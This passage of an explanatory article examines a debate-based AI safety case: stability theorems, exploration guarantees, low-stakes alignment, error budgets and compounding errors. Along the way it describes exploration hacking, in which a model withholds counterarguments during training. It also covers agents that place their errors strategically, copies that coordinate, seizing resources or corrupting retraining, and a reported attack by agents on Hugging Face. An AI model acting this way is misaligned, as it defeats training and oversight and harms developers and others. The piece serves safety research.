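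| Near equilibrium, the system errs in at most a fixed fraction of cases. | A theorem about the rules of the debate, and tests of human judges | Evidence that real questions meet the theorem's conditions and that judges make no serious systematic errors |
| Continued training maintains that rate in use. | Frequent updates that reach every copy of the system | A proof that applies to neural networks |
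| The setting tolerates that rate. | An analysis of how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm | Assurance that separate runs of the agent can't coordinate |

Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. They wrote it partly to find out which evidence would strengthen it most.

### How near is near enough?

The second claim determines how close to equilibrium training has to get. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a version of it under a condition called stability. An argument has stability s if, whenever each subclaim has at most an x chance of being wrong, the main claim has at most an s × x chance of being wrong. For example, the main claim might be that most studies of a drug found that it works, when two-thirds of them did. Removing that majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. If that quarter is chosen at random,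 each favourable study has a 25 per cent chance of being overturned and the majority is certain to disappear, so s is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, s is 100, because one error placed at random gives each step a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and always makes the proof fail.

Let d be the number of levels of subclaims. Payoffs range from −1 to 1, and an honest prover earns 1/sᵈ⁺¹ per debate on average against an honest estimator. The theorem applies if each debater's payoff is within

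ε / sᵈ⁺¹

of the best it could get, where the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds to it. The prover then answers fewer than 5ε of the questions wrongly.

With s = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns 1/256, or about 0.004. To guarantee an error rate below 5 per cent, training must bring each debater to within 1 per cent of that amount, a margin of about 0.00004. An error rate below 0.1 per cent requires a margin fifty times smaller. If every level of the argument were like the hundred-step proof, the honest prover would earn one hundred-millionth, and the margins would shrink in proportion.

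The proof compares an honest prover with one that sometimes gives wrong answers. If a prover answers 10 per cent of questions wrongly, a good enough estimator can hold its payoff to about 90 per cent of an honest prover's, so a prover whose payoff is close to the best available can't be wrong very often. Of the 5ε in the theorem, 2ε comes from imperfect training and ε from the estimator's limited computing power. The remaining 2ε allows for questions on which the prover can't make a stable argument or can't answer all the subclaims.

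These exceptions have to be very rare. In the example with a 5 per cent error rate, each of the two conditions can fail on at most about one question in 26,000. The error rate is an average over the questions, so a prover could be wrong about every question of a rare kind and still satisfy the theorem.

The theorem also does not show that training would find a good enough estimator. The proof builds one by repeatedly correcting an estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. The bound on the estimator's size grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, and a hundredfold when ε is divided by ten. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error, which three of the paper's authors later corrected by changing the definition of stability.

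Buhl and colleagues also need judges without serious shared biases, because training would reward the prover for exploiting those biases. During training, the judge would be a model that imitates people, which could introduce further errors. Some correct answers rest on experience that is hard to turn into a chain of subclaims. Some false answers might go undetected because the prover uses a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge sees only one branch.

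Experiments offer limited support so far. Buhl and colleagues report that debate has helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when debaters and judges had much the same information.

### Rewards that training never finds

Developers can see that a model's reward has stopped rising, but they can't tell from this whether the model is near its best or has never tried something better. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that occurs. If a debater uses a certain winning counterargument once in ten million debates, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it won't appear in a million debates. Training would then level off just as it would if the counterargument didn't exist.

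The mouse that never reaches the cheese misses its reward out of habit, but a more capable system might do so deliberately. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain behaviour during training so that training won't reinforce it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploration Hacking* that sufficiently capable language models could fail this way. In a debate, for example, a model might hold back good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them.

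An exploration guarantee would have to show that the debaters lose little reward by leaving strategies untried, which in the example above means no more than about 0.00004 per debate. If the payoff typically varies by 0.1 from one debate to the next, just reducing the sampling error to that size takes about 6.6 million debates.

Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping the prover fixed and continuing to train the estimator against it. If the prover's payoff then falls substantially, the two had not reached equilibrium. If it doesn't, that is some evidence of equilibrium, but the estimator might still be failing to try the same strategies as before. Developers could also have a model they trust make many attempts and use the best one to set a lower limit on the reward available, but the guarantee requires an upper limit.

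Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a robust exploration guarantee a major gap. They are still optimistic about finding one, because it requires a limit on missed reward rather than a definition of scheming. This advantage depends on the reward being right. If judges make systematic mistakes, a system that explores thoroughly will find them, which is why Turner hoped that real systems would explore less. Buhl and colleagues also admit that their focus on exploration hacking is based mostly on a hunch. Training could get stuck at a poor solution for ordinary reasons, and they have no good evidence that it won't.

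### Low stakes

A system that has reached equilibrium in training may still behave differently in use. In the safety case, developers deal with this by continuing to train the system, running a debate on every answer and action and updating the system at regular intervals. The reasoning comes from Paul Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), which calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions.

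Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, and let T be the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most of order

ρk√T

"Of order" means that there may also be a constant factor, taken as 1 in this example. Suppose one decision can cost at most £10 and the delay is 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the limit is £1 million, or £1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to 10p per decision. But over 10,000 decisions the limit is £100,000, which is the most they could cost anyway, so it guarantees nothing. In general, the limit is useful only when T is larger than k², so halving the delay makes it useful after a quarter as many decisions.

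The formula comes from replacing an aligned system's decisions with the real system's, one at a time. The total loss is the sum of the losses from each replacement, so training only has to make each decision good assuming an aligned system makes all the later ones. If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), the √T then follows from standard results about gradient descent.

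A neural network's loss isn't convex, so this is not a proof for real systems. Christiano expects a similar limit to hold if training can find the aligned system about as easily as the unaligned one. The small experiments give some reason to doubt that, because Elliott and colleagues' mice kept heading for the corner during long plateaus, although the rewards were correct throughout. During such a plateau, total loss grows in proportion to T, not √T.

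Christiano's argument also assumes a perfect objective. Buhl and colleagues add a term for the mistakes that remain after debate training:

ρk√T + ρfT

Here f is the fraction of cases in which the system still errs near equilibrium. If f is 0.1 per cent in the example, the second term is £10,000 over a million decisions, compared with £1 million for the first. The second term exceeds the first only after ten billion decisions. If the delay were a single decision, the two terms would be equal at a million decisions, so shortening the delay can matter more at first than making the feedback more accurate.

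A setting is not low-stakes if an AI system could seize resources or corrupt its own retraining before anyone responded, because a single decision could then make us lose almost everything. But a low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world in which safeguards slow down every large change, but AI systems still make things worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

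### An error budget

Buhl and colleagues try to create a low-stakes setting for their research agent. It works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it might do one or two weeks of human work. It then sends out a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. Before they use the paper, a version of the model trained to check papers debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every time. If each check misses 10 per cent of false papers and the misses are independent, three checks let through one in a thousand false papers. But a paper that exploits a weakness in the judges could pass all three.

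The fourth claim then depends on the number of bad actions. If the agent errs in 0.1 per cent of its actions, it will make about ten errors in a run of 10,000 actions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many errors would cause serious harm. If the errors are independent, the chances of reaching that number in one run are as follows.

| Bad actions needed for serious harm | Chance of reaching that number in one run |
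|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.35% |
| 30 | about 1 in 4 million |

Even if a catastrophe takes 20 bad actions, the chance that at least one of 100 runs reaches that number is about 29 per cent. If a single bad action would be catastrophic, keeping the risk to 1 per cent per run would require an error rate of about one in a million.

The calculation fails if the agent can choose where its errors fall. Over 100 runs of 10,000 actions each, an error rate of 0.1 per cent allows 1,000 bad actions. If all of them fall in one run, a tenth of the actions in that run are bad, but the average error rate is unchanged. Even if the errors are spread evenly, the ten in a single run could be the most harmful ones available. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much damage as a competent adversary could do with it, and require that serious harm would take more errors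 than the agent is likely to make.

Resetting the data centre between runs prevents errors from building up from one run to the next. However, copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do. The delay before retraining also matters, because if the first correction comes after 1,000 actions, an agent that has changed its behaviour could make all 1,000 of them bad.

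At least one developer has begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning treat them as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. This matters for the error budget, which assumes that the data centre is isolated.

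Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail when a few errors can do great harm. They hope to extend the argument by having the system generate many candidate actions and correcting it on those before it acts, but say this would only partly solve the problem.

### Errors that compound

The error budget relies on the 0.1 per cent rate also applying in situations that the agent's own mistakes create, but a rate measured in other situations may not apply there. In imitation learning, for example, a system learns to copy an expert from records of what the expert did. Suppose it makes an error with probability p at each step in situations like those in the records. One error may put it in a situation that no record covers, where it could keep making errors until the task ends.

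In a task of T steps, the chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most p. On average, about half of the task remains at that point, so the expected number of bad steps can reach about

pT²/2

when pT is small. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that the loss from imitation can grow with the square of the task's length in this way. If p is 0.1 per cent and the task has 100 steps, the system could take about five bad steps on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered immediately from each mistake. With 10,000 steps, the first error is almost certain to come early, and the system could take about 9,000 bad steps instead of the ten in the error budget.

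The loss doesn't always grow this fast. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described a method in which the system acts on its own, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, and training includes those answers. If recovering from one error takes at most u steps, the expected loss is roughly upT. If u is 5, that is about 50 steps in a task of 10,000. Continued debate training has a similar advantage, because it uses the situations that the agent reaches. But neither method helps much if a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a data set.

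Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra pointed out in 2024 that the quadratic growth also depends on how the error is measured. If the chance that the system departs from the expert anywhere in a run is at most c, the system loses on average at most c times the value of the whole run, however long it is. They proved that, under certain conditions, the amount of data needed to achieve a given c doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. One condition is that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The result holds for the logarithmic loss, which developers also use to train language models. A small c is still hard to achieve in a long task. If errors are equally likely at every step of a 10,000-step run, a c of 1 per cent allows an error rate of only about one in a million per step.
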